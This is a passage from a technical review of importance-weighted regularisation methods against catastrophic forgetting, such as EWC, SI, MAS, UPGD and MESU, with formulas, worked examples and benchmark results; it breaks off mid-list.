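The score falls as the Fisher information rises. If $\epsilon$ is large, the score is proportional to SI's undivided sum. Chaudhry and colleagues trained with Adam, which should weaken the inverse relation but not remove it.

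They compared their method with the running Fisher alone and with the original SI. This is the closest they came to an ablation, as they did not remove one term at a time. The table gives average accuracy in per cent. In the class-incremental tests, every network also trained on a few stored examples, 10 per old class for MNIST and 25 for CIFAR-100.

| | Split MNIST, task-incremental | CIFAR-100, task-incremental | Split MNIST, class-incremental | CIFAR-100, class-incremental |
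|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 90.3 | 44.4 | 73.7 | 12.9 |
| Running Fisher | 99.3 | 72.8 | 79.7 | 33.6 |
| SI | 99.3 | 73.2 | 78.7 | 33.6 |
| Riemannian Walk | 99.3 | 74.2 | 82.5 | 34.0 |

The combination beat the better of the two single scores by 2.8 points on class-incremental MNIST and by a point or less elsewhere. On task-incremental CIFAR-100, it forgot slightly more than SI, and its lead came from learning the new tasks better. The comparison did not include the running Fisher added to the original SI score, so it is unknown whether dividing by the KL divergence contributed anything.

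### The side that training never visited

SI's surrogate loss is symmetric around the anchor, but training approached the anchor from one side only. Park, Hong and colleagues (2019), in *Continual Learning by Asymmetric Loss Approximation with Single-Side Overestimation*, keep a parabola on that side and make it steeper on the other:

$$\text{penalty}_i=\begin{cases}\Omega_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)^2&\text{on the side that training crossed}\\(a\,\Omega_i+\epsilon)\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)^2&\text{on the other side}\end{cases}$$

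The constant $a$ is greater than 1, and the small $\epsilon$ gives even a weight with zero importance some resistance on the unvisited side.

As evidence, Park and colleagues plotted how the loss on a permuted MNIST task changes when a single weight moves away from its trained value. The curves are clearly lopsided, but they always put the steeper half on the right, so the plots don't show whether the unvisited side is usually steeper. The method makes that side steeper as a precaution, because an underestimate lets the network overwrite old knowledge, while an overestimate only restricts new learning.

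They also change how SI combines tasks. SI adds the new task's score to the old importance, although the surrogate for the old tasks is a parabola centred on the old anchor. Suppose this surrogate is $2\theta^2$, the new task's loss is $(\theta-3)^2$, and the penalty strength is 1. Training moves the weight from 0 to 1, where the sum of the surrogate and the new loss is lowest. Around that point the sum rises by 3 times the squared distance, so the correct importance is 3.

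The new loss falls from 9 to 4. SI divides this drop of 5 by the squared displacement of 1 and adds the old importance of 2, which gives 7. SI's formula assumes that the new task's loss has reached its own minimum, but the penalty stopped the weight well short of that point.

Park and colleagues also count the rise in the old surrogate, which went from 0 to 2. The net fall is 3, which gives the correct importance. For a symmetric surrogate, their rule amounts to

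$$\Omega_i^{\text{new}}=\frac{\omega_i}{\Delta_i^2}-c\,\Omega_i^{\text{old}}$$

so it subtracts the old importance where SI adds it.

The rule fails for a weight that doesn't move during the new task, because the net fall and the squared displacement are both zero. A damping term in the denominator would then make the importance zero, erasing the protection from earlier tasks. An implementation should keep the old importance for such weights.

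A larger penalty strength $c$ now holds the weights more firmly during training, but it also subtracts more from the next importance. Park and colleagues therefore use separate constants for the two calculations, which means more settings to tune. The method needs little extra storage, only one sign per weight to record which side training came from.

On 30 permuted MNIST tasks, the method reached 94.4 per cent average accuracy, compared with 75.2 for SI and 73.8 for EWC. Forgetting was 2.7 points, compared with 23.2 for SI. Results for different values of $a$ help to separate the two changes:

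| Value of $a$ | 0.8 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after 30 tasks (%) | 91 | 92 | 94 | 94 | 94 | 94 |
| Accuracy after 100 tasks (%) | 59 | 62 | 79 | 79 | 78 | 75 |

At $a=1$ the penalty is essentially symmetric, and accuracy after 30 tasks is 92 per cent, so most of the lead over SI at that point must come from the corrected importance and the separate constants. After 100 tasks, making one side steeper adds another 17 points of accuracy.

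The lead over SI was smaller on photographs. On 30 tasks of three classes each from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, accuracy was 69.7 per cent, compared with 63.2 per cent for SI. On 30 tasks from Tiny ImageNet, it was 59.4 per cent, about 10 points above SI and slightly above the 58.9 per cent achieved by networks trained separately for each task.

### Estimating the loss if a weight were removed

Both of these methods store new anchors when a task ends. Elsayed and Mahmood (2024), in *Addressing Loss of Plasticity and Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning*, wanted a method for a stream of single examples whose task changes without warning. Their utility-based perturbed gradient descent (UPGD) scores a weight by how much the loss would rise if the weight were set to zero. An exact answer would take one extra run of the network per weight, so they estimate it from a second-order Taylor expansion:

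$$U_i=L(\theta_i=0)-L(\theta)\;\approx\;-g_i\,\theta_i+\tfrac12h_i\,\theta_i^2$$

Here $h_i$ is the second derivative of the loss for that weight. UPGD keeps a running average of this utility, scales it to a number $\bar U_i$ between 0 and 1, and uses it to slow down the update:

$$\theta_i\;\leftarrow\;\theta_i-\eta\,(g_i+n_i)\,(1-\bar U_i)$$

The random noise $n_i$ mainly affects weights of low utility and is meant to prevent loss of plasticity, a gradual decline in a network's ability to learn anything new. The method has no anchor and no penalty. Elsayed and Mahmood approximate the second derivatives so that computation grows only in proportion to the number of weights.

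The update rule protects useful weights less than it appears to. The published algorithm divides each utility by the largest one and passes the result through a sigmoid, which turns 0 into 0.5 and 1 into 0.73. The most useful weight therefore learns at 27 per cent of the full rate, and a weight with zero utility learns at 50 per cent. The algorithm doesn't pull weights back towards their earlier values, so enough steps in one direction will move even the most useful weight far from where it started.

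Using zero as the reference point also changes which weights are rated as important, and a weight whose best value is near zero gets almost no protection. For example, if two weights are both at a minimum, one with a value of 0.01 and a curvature of 100 has a utility of 0.005, while one with a value of 1 and a curvature of 1 has a utility of 0.5. But if a new task shifts each of them by 0.1, the loss rises by 0.5 for the first and by 0.005 for the second.

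Elsayed and Mahmood compared several scores with the exact utility in a small network. The second-order estimate ranked the weights best throughout training. The first-order term $-g_i\theta_i$ became less accurate once learning levelled off, but still did better than squared gradients. Their main experiments nevertheless use the first-order version, so that no method had an advantage from second derivatives.

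In those experiments, each network trained on a million examples, one at a time, and the labels or pixels were reshuffled every few thousand steps. On CIFAR-10 with reshuffled labels, UPGD kept improving, while methods with no protection against forgetting reached at most slightly over 40 per cent accuracy. On a set of handwritten letters and digits, UPGD and a streaming version of EWC kept improving, but streaming versions of SI and Riemannian Walk did not. On MNIST with reshuffled pixels, where old features are useless, streaming EWC steadily lost accuracy, unlike UPGD.

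In these tests, a network is considered to be forgetting if its accuracy on new tasks fails to rise. Old tasks are never retested, so the results show whether useful features survive but not whether the network can still do the old tasks. Suresh, Nkisi-Orji and Wiratunga (2026), in *Relative Parameter Importance in Task-Agnostic Replay-Free Continual Learning*, retested old tasks using the language model BERT with small trainable modules. They measured F1, which combines precision and recall, on a scale of 0 to 100. On five class-incremental tasks that involved sorting requests to a home assistant, UPGD lost an average of 75 points on the earlier tasks. On six domain-incremental tasks drawn from therapy conversations, it lost 3.9 points, compared with 11.9 for training without protection. But UPGD learned the new tasks less well and finished with a lower overall score, 42.6 compared with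 45.3 for training without protection.

### Storing importance as uncertainty

In EWC's Bayesian derivation, an important weight is one whose value the old data determine precisely. Metaplasticity from synaptic uncertainty (MESU), the method in *Bayesian continual learning and forgetting in neural networks*, keeps track of that precision throughout training. Each weight has a mean $\mu_i$ and a variance $\sigma_i^2$, and the network draws its actual weights at random from these distributions. The variance takes the place of the learning rate:

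$$\Delta\mu_i=-\sigma_i^2\,\frac{\partial C}{\partial\mu_i}+\frac{\sigma_i^2}{N\sigma_0^2}\,(\mu_0-\mu_i)$$

$C$ is the loss averaged over the random draws, $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0^2$ are the mean and variance of the prior, and $N$ is the number of recent batches that the network should remember. The second term gradually pulls the weight back towards the prior, so the network forgets old knowledge.

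The variance changes too:

$$\Delta\sigma_i=-\frac{\sigma_i^2}{2}\,\frac{\partial C}{\partial\sigma_i}+\frac{\sigma_i}{2N\sigma_0^2}\,(\sigma_0^2-\sigma_i^2)$$

Where the loss curves upwards, spreading out a weight's possible values raises the average loss, so the first term shrinks the variance. The second pulls it back towards the prior. For a loss with curvature $h_i$, the derivative $\partial C/\partial\sigma_i$ is $h_i\sigma_i$, and the two terms balance at

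$$\sigma_i^2=\frac{1}{N h_i+1/\sigma_0^2}$$

With $N=1{,}000$ and a prior variance of 0.01, a weight with a curvature of 1 settles at a variance of about 0.0009. A weight with no curvature stays at 0.01 and learns eleven times as fast. When $Nh_i$ is much larger than $1/\sigma_0^2$, the variance is inversely proportional to the Hessian's diagonal.

Without the memory window, the variances of all weights with any curvature would keep shrinking towards zero, and the network would gradually stop learning. An earlier Bayesian method without such a window had this problem on 200 permuted MNIST tasks, and its accuracy on new tasks fell to around 70 per cent. In the same test, with only 50 hidden units, MESU reached 91.4 per cent on the tasks within its window, compared with 88.5 per cent for an online version of EWC and 87.0 per cent for SI.

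MESU also beat EWC and SI on eight of the eleven tasks when trained on CIFAR-10 followed by ten tasks from CIFAR-100. The experimenters then split every task into up to 16 pieces and interleaved the pieces. EWC and SI lost much of their accuracy because they computed importance at boundaries that no longer separated one task from another, while MESU remained much more accurate than ordinary training.

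MESU stores two numbers per weight and needs no separate anchor, but it must draw the weights several times for each gradient and each prediction, which is slow for very large networks. Averaging predictions over several draws can raise accuracy by itself, so comparisons with ordinary networks don't isolate the quality of the importance estimate. As with the true Fisher, MESU's protection weakens as a classifier's predictions become confident.

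Schug, Benzing and Steger (2021), in *Presynaptic stochasticity improves energy efficiency and helps alleviate the stability-plasticity dilemma*, store importance in a quantity that real synapses have. When a nerve impulse arrives, a synapse often fails to release its chemical signal. In their model, each connection transmits with a release probability $p_i$ and otherwise contributes nothing. After every step,

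$$p_i\;\leftarrow\;\begin{cases}p_i+p_{\text{up}}&\text{if }|g_i|>g_{\text{lim}}\\p_i-p_{\text{down}}&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

and the weight learns at a rate proportional to $1-p_i$. The probability can't fall below 0.25, and it freezes once it passes a set threshold.

For common gradient distributions, though not all, a gradient exceeds the limit more often when its average square is larger, which links the score to the Fisher. The score depends on how often the gradient exceeds the limit, not by how much. In the main continual-learning experiments, the steps up and down were almost equal, at 0.0516 and 0.0520, so $p_i$ tends to rise if the gradient exceeds the limit more than about half the time and to fall otherwise. The resulting protection is close to all-or-nothing. Freezing has the advantage that the protection remains when the gradients later vanish.

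Schug and colleagues tested the score directly by deleting connections from a trained digit classifier. Accuracy fell much less when they deleted connections with low release probabilities first than when they deleted connections at random. The model also beat EWC on a version of Split MNIST where the network classifies digits as odd or even, and did about as well or better on other benchmarks.

Some of that success has little to do with the importance score. In a control experiment, every connection transmitted with probability 0.5, while hidden copies of $p_i$ still set the learning rates. Accuracy fell by 1.4 points on Split MNIST and by 5.6 points on permuted MNIST. Schug and colleagues think learned release probabilities make the network rely on fewer connections, which reduces the overlap between tasks. The method stores only one extra number per weight, but it has four settings to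 tune besides the learning rate.

### Comparing old tasks with the new one

EWC, SI and MAS protect a weight according to its importance for old tasks, however much the new task needs it. Suresh and colleagues take both into account. They first train a temporary copy of the network on the new task without a penalty and compute MAS scores for it. Apart from a tiny constant in the denominator, the relative importance is

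$$r_i=\frac{\Omega_i^{\text{old}}}{\Omega_i^{\text{old}}+\Omega_i^{\text{new}}}$$

They then train the real network with $\Omega_i^{\text{old}}$ multiplied by $r_i$ and by a constant, which is larger when $r_i$ is above a cutoff. Suppose the old importance is 4, the cutoff is 0.5, and the constant is 2 above the cutoff and 1 below it. If the weight's score on the new task is 1, $r_i$ is 0.8 and the importance rises to 6.4. If the score is 12, $r_i$ is 0.25 and the importance drops to 1.

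The aim is to free weights that both tasks use, so that training on the new task can also improve the old one. This works if both tasks benefit from moving these weights in the same direction. If they need opposite changes, the method removes protection from the weights where the conflict does the most damage.

Suresh and colleagues' method had the best overall F1 in both of their tests. On the home-assistant requests it scored 34.2, compared with 31.2 for the best rival, which combines MAS scores with a different use of a temporary network. On the therapy conversations it scored 50.5, compared with 50.0 for the best rival. These leads are small relative to the variation between task orders, which had standard deviations of 7.4 and 4.8 points. The comparison did not include plain MAS, so it is unclear how much the ratio contributes. The method also needs an extra training run for every new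 task.

### Language models and low-rank adapters

Importance penalties are less common in work on large language models. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual learning for these models, gives two reasons. Statistics for each weight become prohibitive with billions of weights, and many users now train only small added modules, which already protect the rest of the model. Storing one importance value and one anchor value per weight as 32-bit numbers takes 56 gigabytes for a model with 7 billion weights. It takes only 160 megabytes for 20 million trainable weights in added modules, but whether a penalty adds to the protection these modules already provide is an open question.

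Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular way to build such modules, keeps a pretrained weight matrix fixed and adds the product of two thin trainable matrices, $BA$. Doubling every entry of $B$ and halving every entry of $A$ leaves this product unchanged, so the model computes the same function. A penalty based on MAS scores would still change, as it would with rescaled ReLU layers.

*LoRA-Based Continual Learning with Constraints on Critical Parameter Changes* (2025), which applies LoRA to image models, uses a score that avoids this problem. It multiplies each weight by its gradient, and this product is the first-order part of UPGD's utility apart from the sign. Doubling a weight halves its gradient, so the product stays the same. The method smooths the product over training, multiplies it by a measure of its uncertainty, and averages the result over each matrix. It uses these averages to rank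 whole matrices, so it can't distinguish important entries from unimportant ones within a matrix.

Gradient clipping and coordinate resets complicate the use of SI with adapters. Language-model training often clips gradients, which means shortening those that are too long. *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* multiplies the unclipped gradient by the weight's actual change, which is the correct product for a first-order estimate of the loss decrease. O-LoRA, a variant of LoRA, also resets the adapter's coordinates at every task boundary, so an importance score from the previous task no longer refers to the same direction in the model.

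*Efficient Task Adaptation in Large Language Models via Selective Parameter Optimization* (2026) selects which weights to tune based on their importance. After general training, it scores each weight by its gradients on a general dataset and treats weights with large gradients as important for the model's general ability. Like EWC's scores, these scores can miss weights that matter for data the model already fits well.

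*Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that importance-weighted penalties fail to preserve old facts in language models. It treats EWC as a typical example, but its argument covers the quadratic penalty with any importance measure. If it is correct, a better importance score would not be enough to prevent the forgetting.

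## Turning scores into protection: accumulation, scale and penalty strength

Even good importance scores can protect a network badly. Before using them, the user has to combine the scores from successive tasks, put them on a common scale and choose a penalty strength. Mistakes in these steps can reduce accuracy more than a poor choice between EWC, SI and MAS.

### One penalty per task or a single anchor

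For a third task, Kirkpatrick and colleagues suggested keeping the network close to the weights learned for both task A and task B, using either two separate quadratic penalties or their sum. The two options are equivalent, since a sum of quadratics is itself a quadratic. Huszár objects that either one counts task A twice. Training on task B already included a penalty for moving away from task A's weights, so the resulting weights are a compromise between the two tasks.

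Suppose three tasks have the losses $\theta^2$, $(\theta-3)^2$ and $(\theta-6)^2$, the importances are exact and the penalty strength is 1. Training on all three together gives a weight of 3. When the tasks are trained in sequence, the weight is 0 after the first and 1.5 after the second. With separate anchors, the penalty during the third task is $\theta^2+(\theta-1.5)^2$, and the weight ends at 2.5, too close to the first task's optimum. With a single anchor and summed importance, the penalty is $2(\theta-1.5)^2$, and the weight ends at 3, the same as in joint training. Huszár adds that tuning can hide the bias, because a larger penalty strength for later tasks offsets it.

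A single anchor also keeps storage constant as tasks are added. For 50 tasks and a network of 217,000 weights, *Progress & Compress* (Schwarz, Luketina and colleagues, 2018) reports 11.1 million stored numbers with one penalty per task and 446,000 with a single penalty.

Separate penalties are still useful if an old dataset might come back, because the user can drop its penalty and train on it as if it were new. To avoid double counting, Huszár moves each penalty's centre. The new centre is the total importance times the latest weight, minus the sum of each earlier importance times its centre, all divided by the new task's importance. In the example, the second task's centre becomes $(2\times1.5-1\times0)/1=3$, which is that task's optimum. Each importance has to include its task's penalty strength, which Huszár's printed formula leaves out of the denominator.

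In a real network the single anchor is only approximate, because the old Fisher values describe the curvature at the old weights. When Schwarz and colleagues trained a very small network on five permuted MNIST tasks, deliberately without tuning, separate penalties preserved the first task better than a single anchor. On 50 handwritten alphabets from the Omniglot dataset, they found no significant difference in how well the network remembered the first alphabet. Average accuracy after one pass through all the alphabets was 70.0 per cent with a single anchor and 67.3 per cent with separate penalties. This gap is smaller than the variation between task orders, so the single anchor is the better default.

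### Why running sums freeze a network

By the spring formula, a weight moves a fraction $h/(h+2c\,\Omega)$ of the way to the new task's best value. If each task adds enough importance to raise $2c\,\Omega$ by $h$, the weight moves 50 per cent of the way after one earlier task, 9 per cent after ten and 1 per cent after a hundred. *NORACL* (2026) repeats a derivation by Kirkpatrick and colleagues that gives the same kind of decline for EWC in a network of fixed size, where the share of new information that the weights can take up falls as a power of the number of tasks.

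A shrinking share can be appropriate. If a weight's best value is the same for ten old tasks but different for an eleventh, moving it one eleventh of the way is the best compromise. A diagonal penalty does harm because it also opposes combined weight changes that would leave the old outputs intact, and this unnecessary resistance grows with every task.

Schwarz and colleagues limit the sum by shrinking the old total before adding the new scores:

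$$\Omega_i\;\leftarrow\;\gamma\,\Omega_i+\Omega_i^{\text{new}}$$

This is online EWC. With $\gamma=0.95$, the total can't exceed 20 times a typical task's score. A task keeps 60 per cent of its weight in the total after ten more tasks and 8 per cent after 49, so the network forgets its oldest tasks gradually. When the network revisited the same tasks several times, a lower $\gamma$ could raise the final score, because each visit restored what the network had lost.

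Accumulated penalties may not be what stops networks from learning. On a new Atari game, networks trained with EWC or online EWC reached only 49 to 57 per cent of the score of a network trained on that game alone. Schwarz and colleagues attribute the shortfall to accumulated penalties, but it was about as large after one earlier game as after five, which suggests that the penalty was too strong from the start.

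A single demanding task can also make a network rigid. Ehret and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step, to repeat binary patterns. Average importance rose quickly with the length of the pattern the network had to remember, but not when the sequence was padded with zeros that it did not have to remember. Decay between tasks does not solve this problem, because the scores are already high after one task.

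### Different units, different strengths

A penalty built from Fisher scores is in units of loss, as SI's is. MAS scores are in squared output per unit of weight, so the penalty strength has to make the conversion. Scores with the same units can also differ greatly in size, as the best strengths in Benzing's experiments show:

| | Permuted MNIST | Split CIFAR-10/100 |
|---|---|---|
| SI | 0.2 | 5 |
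| SOS | 1 | 500 |
| MAS on probabilities | 500 | 200 |
| EWC | 1,000 | 50,000 |

At these strengths, the four methods were within 1.3 percentage points of each other on CIFAR and within 0.2 on MNIST. Comparing them all at the same strength would mostly measure how far each was from its own best value. The best strengths also differ between benchmarks. EWC's is fifty times higher on CIFAR than on MNIST, while MAS's is lower.

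Theory is little help in setting EWC's penalty strength, $c$. If both losses are averages over examples, the Bayesian derivation makes $c$ half the ratio of old examples to new ones, which is 5 for CIFAR-10 followed by a CIFAR-100 task a tenth of its size. The best value was 10,000 times larger, as expected if the Fisher had nearly vanished by the end of training. SI's best strength was much closer to its theoretical value of 1.

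Aryal puts the scores on a common scale by dividing each task's scores by their mean before adding them:

$$\Omega_i\;\leftarrow\;\Omega_i+\frac{\Omega_i^{\text{new}}}{\operatorname{mean}(\Omega^{\text{new}})}$$

Every task then adds the same total protection. Without shrinkage and with Adam as the optimiser, the selected strengths for EWC, SI and MAS were between 0.003 and 0.01 on permuted MNIST and between 3 and 33 on Split CIFAR-100. The strengths now differ between methods by a factor of about ten at most, but they still differ between benchmarks by a factor of a thousand or more. Normalising therefore makes methods easier to compare, though each new problem still needs its own search for the penalty strength.

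Schwarz and colleagues normalise the Fisher for a different reason. They argue that in reinforcement learning the Fisher is larger when a network chooses its actions more deterministically, so some games would get more protection than others. For a softmax classifier, the Fisher tends to shrink as predictions become more confident, as the formula $p(1-p)$ shows, but tasks still end up with unequal protection.

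Normalising discards real differences between tasks as well as arbitrary ones. Suppose task A gives two weights scores of 8 and 0, and task B gives them 0 and 2. Dividing each task's scores by their mean, 4 for A and 1 for B, and then adding them gives both weights an importance of 2. If the original scores were accurate, moving the first weight does four times as much damage as moving the second by the same amount, but the penalty treats both moves alike. That may be acceptable when the goal is good average accuracy over tasks, but it is a poor choice when one task matters more or has far more data.

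Giving every task the same mean score also favours tasks that use few weights. If one task relies on 10 of 1,000 weights and another on all 1,000, with equal scores on every weight they use, normalising protects each of the first task's ten weights 100 times as strongly as each of the second task's. Normalising also enlarges scores that have shrunk almost to zero. *Order parameters and phase transitions of continual learning in deep neural networks* (2024) normalises the squared gradient of a task's loss. That gradient is close to zero at a minimum, so the scaled scores may mainly reflect where training happened to stop.

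Dividing every task's scores by the first task's mean score is a compromise. It gives the penalty strength a more consistent meaning but keeps the differences between tasks, including unwanted ones such as those caused by SI's dependence on the number of training steps.

### Choosing the strength without old data

Researchers usually choose the penalty strength that gives the best final accuracy over all tasks, as Ehret and colleagues did. This requires data from the old tasks, which a deployed system may no longer have.

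The most direct substitute is a pilot run on similar tasks whose data the user may keep. Aryal tried seven strengths, each ten times the last, on a shortened sequence of four or five tasks. The full sequence was then run with the best one, a third of it and three times it. In 20 of 27 cases the best of these three was the lowest or the highest, so the optimum may have been outside the range. A short pilot therefore finds the order of magnitude at best. Greater precision is often unnecessary. In Benzing's CIFAR experiments, for example, MAS reached 74.2 per cent validation accuracy at a strength of 200 and 74.1 at 1,000.

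With only the new task's data, the user can measure how much the penalty lowers accuracy on that task, but not how much forgetting it prevents. Raising the strength until accuracy on the new task starts to fall, as in the original MAS experiments, favours retention of old tasks. The value of the penalty gives a rough estimate of forgetting. Huszár points out that a separate penalty for each task, with corrected centres, approximates the rise in that task's loss and so can track how well the network still performs it. This works only if the scores are about the right size. If the Fisher values had shrunk to almost zero, the estimate would stay near zero however much the network forgot.

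### When a strong penalty makes training diverge

A large importance can make training unstable. Each step of plain gradient descent corrects a weight's distance from its anchor by $2\eta c\,\Omega$ times that distance. If this factor is too large, the weight overshoots the anchor and lands further away than it started. Momentum, which carries a fraction $\mu$ of each step over into the next, raises the limit somewhat. Aryal's condition for stability amounts to

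$$\eta\,c\,\Omega_i\le 1+\mu$$

With a learning rate of 0.01, momentum of 0.9 and a penalty strength of 1, a weight with an importance of 300 makes training unstable. The product of learning rate, strength and importance is 3, above the limit of 1.9. If the weight starts 0.1 above its anchor, the penalty alone moves it to −0.5, then 1.96, then −7.6 over three steps. One weight with an extreme score is therefore enough to ruin the run, and the curvature of the task's own loss lowers the limit further.

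A smaller learning rate would restore stability but slow down every weight. Aryal instead leaves the penalty out of the gradient and applies it after each optimiser step as an exact proximal step:

$$\theta_i\;\leftarrow\;\frac{\theta_i+k_i\,\theta_i^*}{1+k_i},\qquad k_i=2\eta\,c\,\Omega_i$$

The result is a weighted average of the weight and its anchor, so it can't overshoot the anchor. In the example, $k$ is 6, and one step shrinks the distance from 0.1 to 0.014.

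The change also affects how large the penalty strength must be. Momentum of 0.9 multiplies the effect of a steady task gradient by ten, but it doesn't amplify the proximal step, which is applied outside the momentum calculation. The proximal version therefore needs ten times the strength to hold a weight at the same point against the same gradient.

SI occasionally diverged under stochastic gradient descent with momentum, and Benzing suspected that the penalty was the cause. Adam is less likely to diverge in this way because it scales each step by the recent size of the gradient.

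### Implementation choices that change the results

In domain-incremental tests, Benzing could often improve published results for EWC, SI and unprotected training by more than 10 per cent just by choosing better settings. The distribution of the random starting weights mattered considerably for SI, and training for 200 epochs per task instead of 20 raised SI's accuracy on permuted MNIST from 97.2 to 98 per cent.

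SI computes importance from the gradient of the task loss alone. If it used the total gradient, which includes the penalty, a weight that moved back towards its anchor would gain importance for lowering the penalty, even if the move did nothing for the new task.

In the CIFAR experiments, Benzing trained with dropout but computed SI's gradient without it, which takes an extra pass through the network at each step. If the training update and SI's gradient used the same dropout pattern, the noise from switching off units would be squared in SI's sum, as batch noise is.

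The blog post *Improving Weight Regularization Continual Learning Baselines* describes how to counter vanishing gradients by softening the network's predictions, making them less confident, while computing the scores. A coefficient $\beta$ in the loss controls the softening. If $\beta$ multiplies the logits, a value of 0.005 makes all classes almost equally probable. In class-incremental Split MNIST, where EWC had scored no better than a network that remembers only the last task, softening raised accuracy from 27 to 54 per cent. The set-up also included gradient clipping, momentum and a single hidden layer, and according to the post, the benefit of $\beta$ depends on such settings. Softening also changes the size of the scores, so part of the gain could come from a better effective penalty strength.

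SI's best penalty strength on CIFAR was 5 when Benzing re-initialised the network before each task and 0.5 otherwise, because re-initialised weights start far from their anchors.

Benzing and Aryal both reset Adam between tasks. Without a reset, Adam divides the new task's gradients by an average left over from the old task. If gradients were around 0.01 at the end of the old task and are 1 at the start of the new one, the first step is about three times the learning rate, and the tenth is more than six times. The quadratic penalty does little to limit these large steps because the weights are still near their anchors.

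In Aryal's task-incremental tests, each task had its own output layer, and the penalty excluded these layers. Training on a new task doesn't change an old task's output layer, so it needs no protection. A shared output layer changes with every task, so it needs the penalty as much as the rest of the network does.

### Learning without task boundaries

All these rules assume that somebody announces the end of a task. Aljundi, Kelchtermans and Tuytelaars (2018), in *Task-Free Continual Learning*, removed that assumption from MAS by letting the training loss decide when to update the scores:

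1. Keep the most recent losses in a sliding window.
2. When their mean and spread both fall below set thresholds, treat this as a plateau. Compute new MAS scores and store the current weights as anchors.
3. Wait for a peak before looking for another plateau. A peak occurs when the window's mean exceeds the last plateau's mean by more than one standard deviation.

If the last plateau had a mean loss of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.05, the mean loss has to rise above 0.25 before the network can update its scores again. This prevents repeated updates on the same material. But a slow drift that never raises the loss that far wouldn't trigger an update, so the scores would become outdated.

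The latest few inputs may all come from one scene, so the method computes its scores on a buffer of up to 100 examples with the highest losses. The network also trains on this buffer at every step. In a small synthetic test, the buffer improved learning, but preventing forgetting also required the MAS penalty. The method also outperformed ordinary online training at recognising actors' faces in television series and at teaching a robot to avoid collisions. A mislabelled example tends to keep a high loss, so it could stay in the buffer for a long time.

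Adding up the scores from every plateau would make them very large, and gradients would explode once the scores passed the stability limit. Aljundi and colleagues instead average the scores over all updates, which they found more stable than a decaying sum. The average doesn't keep growing, but a weight that mattered at only one of ten plateaus keeps a tenth of its original score.

SI is harder to adapt because it needs a starting point for measuring displacement as well as an anchor. *Free-Energy-Gated Plasticity for Real-Time Online Motor Learning in Physical Human-Robot Interaction* uses a continuously updated version that divides by the sum of squared steps and keeps the anchor at the random initial weights. The paper's printed formula gives useful steps a positive score only if a weight's change is defined as its old value minus its new one.

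The robot's network had to learn three arm movements from a continuous stream. The two relevant measures are how often all three movements appeared in the sequence the network generated on its own, and how often a movement still appeared once it was no longer among the last 500 observations.

| | All three movements present (%) | Absent movement retained (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 18.9 | 0.0 |
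| SI, strength 0.00001 (best) | 28.8 | 0.4 |
| SI, strength 0.001 | 0.0 | not given |
| Learning rate tied to prediction error | 45.9 | 23.1 |

At strengths of 0.01 and above, none of the movements generated with SI were recognisable, and there was no useful middle range. Judging by the formula, this is probably because the penalty approaches full strength almost immediately, before the network has learned anything, and then pulls the weights towards random values. The first steps are about 0.001 in size, so their squares already match the damping term of 0.000001. The slow decay of the contributions can't correct this, because it removes at most 3 per cent of any contribution over the session's roughly 30,000 weight updates.

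The study doesn't report how large SI's weight updates were over time, so it is unclear whether they shrank steadily or were small from the start. The SI results also come from a single network initialisation. They are evidence against the version of SI tested, and a version that moved its anchor at loss plateaus might do better.

*Unipolar Neuron Networks Trained by Recirculation for Reward-Based Continual Learning* (2026) uses no anchor. Each weight's importance is a decaying sum of its recent changes, and high importance slows its learning. With a decay of 0.0002 per step, the memory covers about 5,000 steps, longer than the training on one task. When a weight stops changing, its learning rate slowly recovers, so the network can't freeze permanently. But the score measures only how much a weight has changed, not whether the loss depends on it, so a weight that still matters for an old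 task loses its protection if it stays unchanged for long enough.

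## Checking an estimate and choosing between methods

EWC, SI and MAS each give every weight a single importance score, and the quadratic penalty adds a separate term for each weight. But the harm from changing one weight often depends on how the others change, so the penalty can be poor even if every score is estimated perfectly.

### Effects that one number per weight leaves out

Take a network with two weights and the output $y=(a+b)x$. For the input $x=1$, suppose the old task's loss is half the squared change in the output. If the weights change by $\Delta a$ and $\Delta b$, the real damage and the penalty built from the exact diagonal curvature are

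$$\text{damage}=\tfrac12(\Delta a+\Delta b)^2,\qquad \text{penalty}=\tfrac12\Delta a^2+\tfrac12\Delta b^2$$

Raising $a$ by 1 and lowering $b$ by 1 does not change the output, so the damage is 0, but the penalty is 1. Raising both by 1 does damage of 2, and the penalty is still 1. More data would not help, because both scores are already exact.

The error depends on how one describes the network. Written in terms of the sum $s=a+b$ and the difference $d=a-b$, the damage is $\tfrac12s^2$, and a diagonal penalty is exactly right. *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* gives the general rule for such a change of description. If $J$ holds the derivatives of the old weights with respect to the new ones, the curvature matrix becomes

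$$H_{\text{new}}=J^\top H_{\text{old}}\,J$$

The change removes the off-diagonal entries in this example, but such changes usually create them, even when the old matrix was diagonal. A method that keeps one score per weight cannot store these entries.

Some methods keep more of the matrix than its diagonal. Benzing lists one that stores the Fisher in blocks, one that uses the full Hessian for small networks, and one that rotates the network so that the latest Fisher is diagonal. Storage limits the first two. For a network with 570,000 weights, the full matrix has about 325 billion entries, or 1.3 terabytes as 32-bit numbers. If those weights are split between two hidden layers of 410,000 and 160,000, one block per layer still requires more than 190 billion entries, so a practical method has to approximate the blocks too. Benzing's experiments include only diagonal scores, so they don't show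 how much accuracy a method loses by leaving out the other entries.

Even the full matrix misses some dependencies. Suppose a model outputs $y=\max(ax,bx)$, with $a=2$ and $b=1.9$, and the target is 2 for an input of 1. Only $a$ affects the output, so the gradient for $b$ is zero, and both MAS and the Fisher give $b$ a score of zero. (SI may give it a positive score if $b$ was the larger weight earlier in training.) Yet raising $b$ by 1 changes the output to 2.9, which increases the loss, defined as half the squared error, from 0 to 0.405.

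The weight $b$ also works as a backup. If $a$ drops by 1 and $b$ stays the same, the output falls only to 1.9 and the loss is 0.005. If a new task has already lowered $b$ by 1, the same drop in $a$ takes the output to 1 and the loss to 0.5. The Hessian's entire row for $b$ is zero, so storing the off-diagonal entries would not reveal that $b$ acts as a backup.

### Testing a score on the old task

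How much these effects matter in a particular network is something one can measure while the old data are still available, or in a pilot run on similar tasks:

1. Train on task A, compute the scores, and hold back some of task A's data for testing.
2. Within each layer, sort the weights by score and divide them into about ten groups of equal size.
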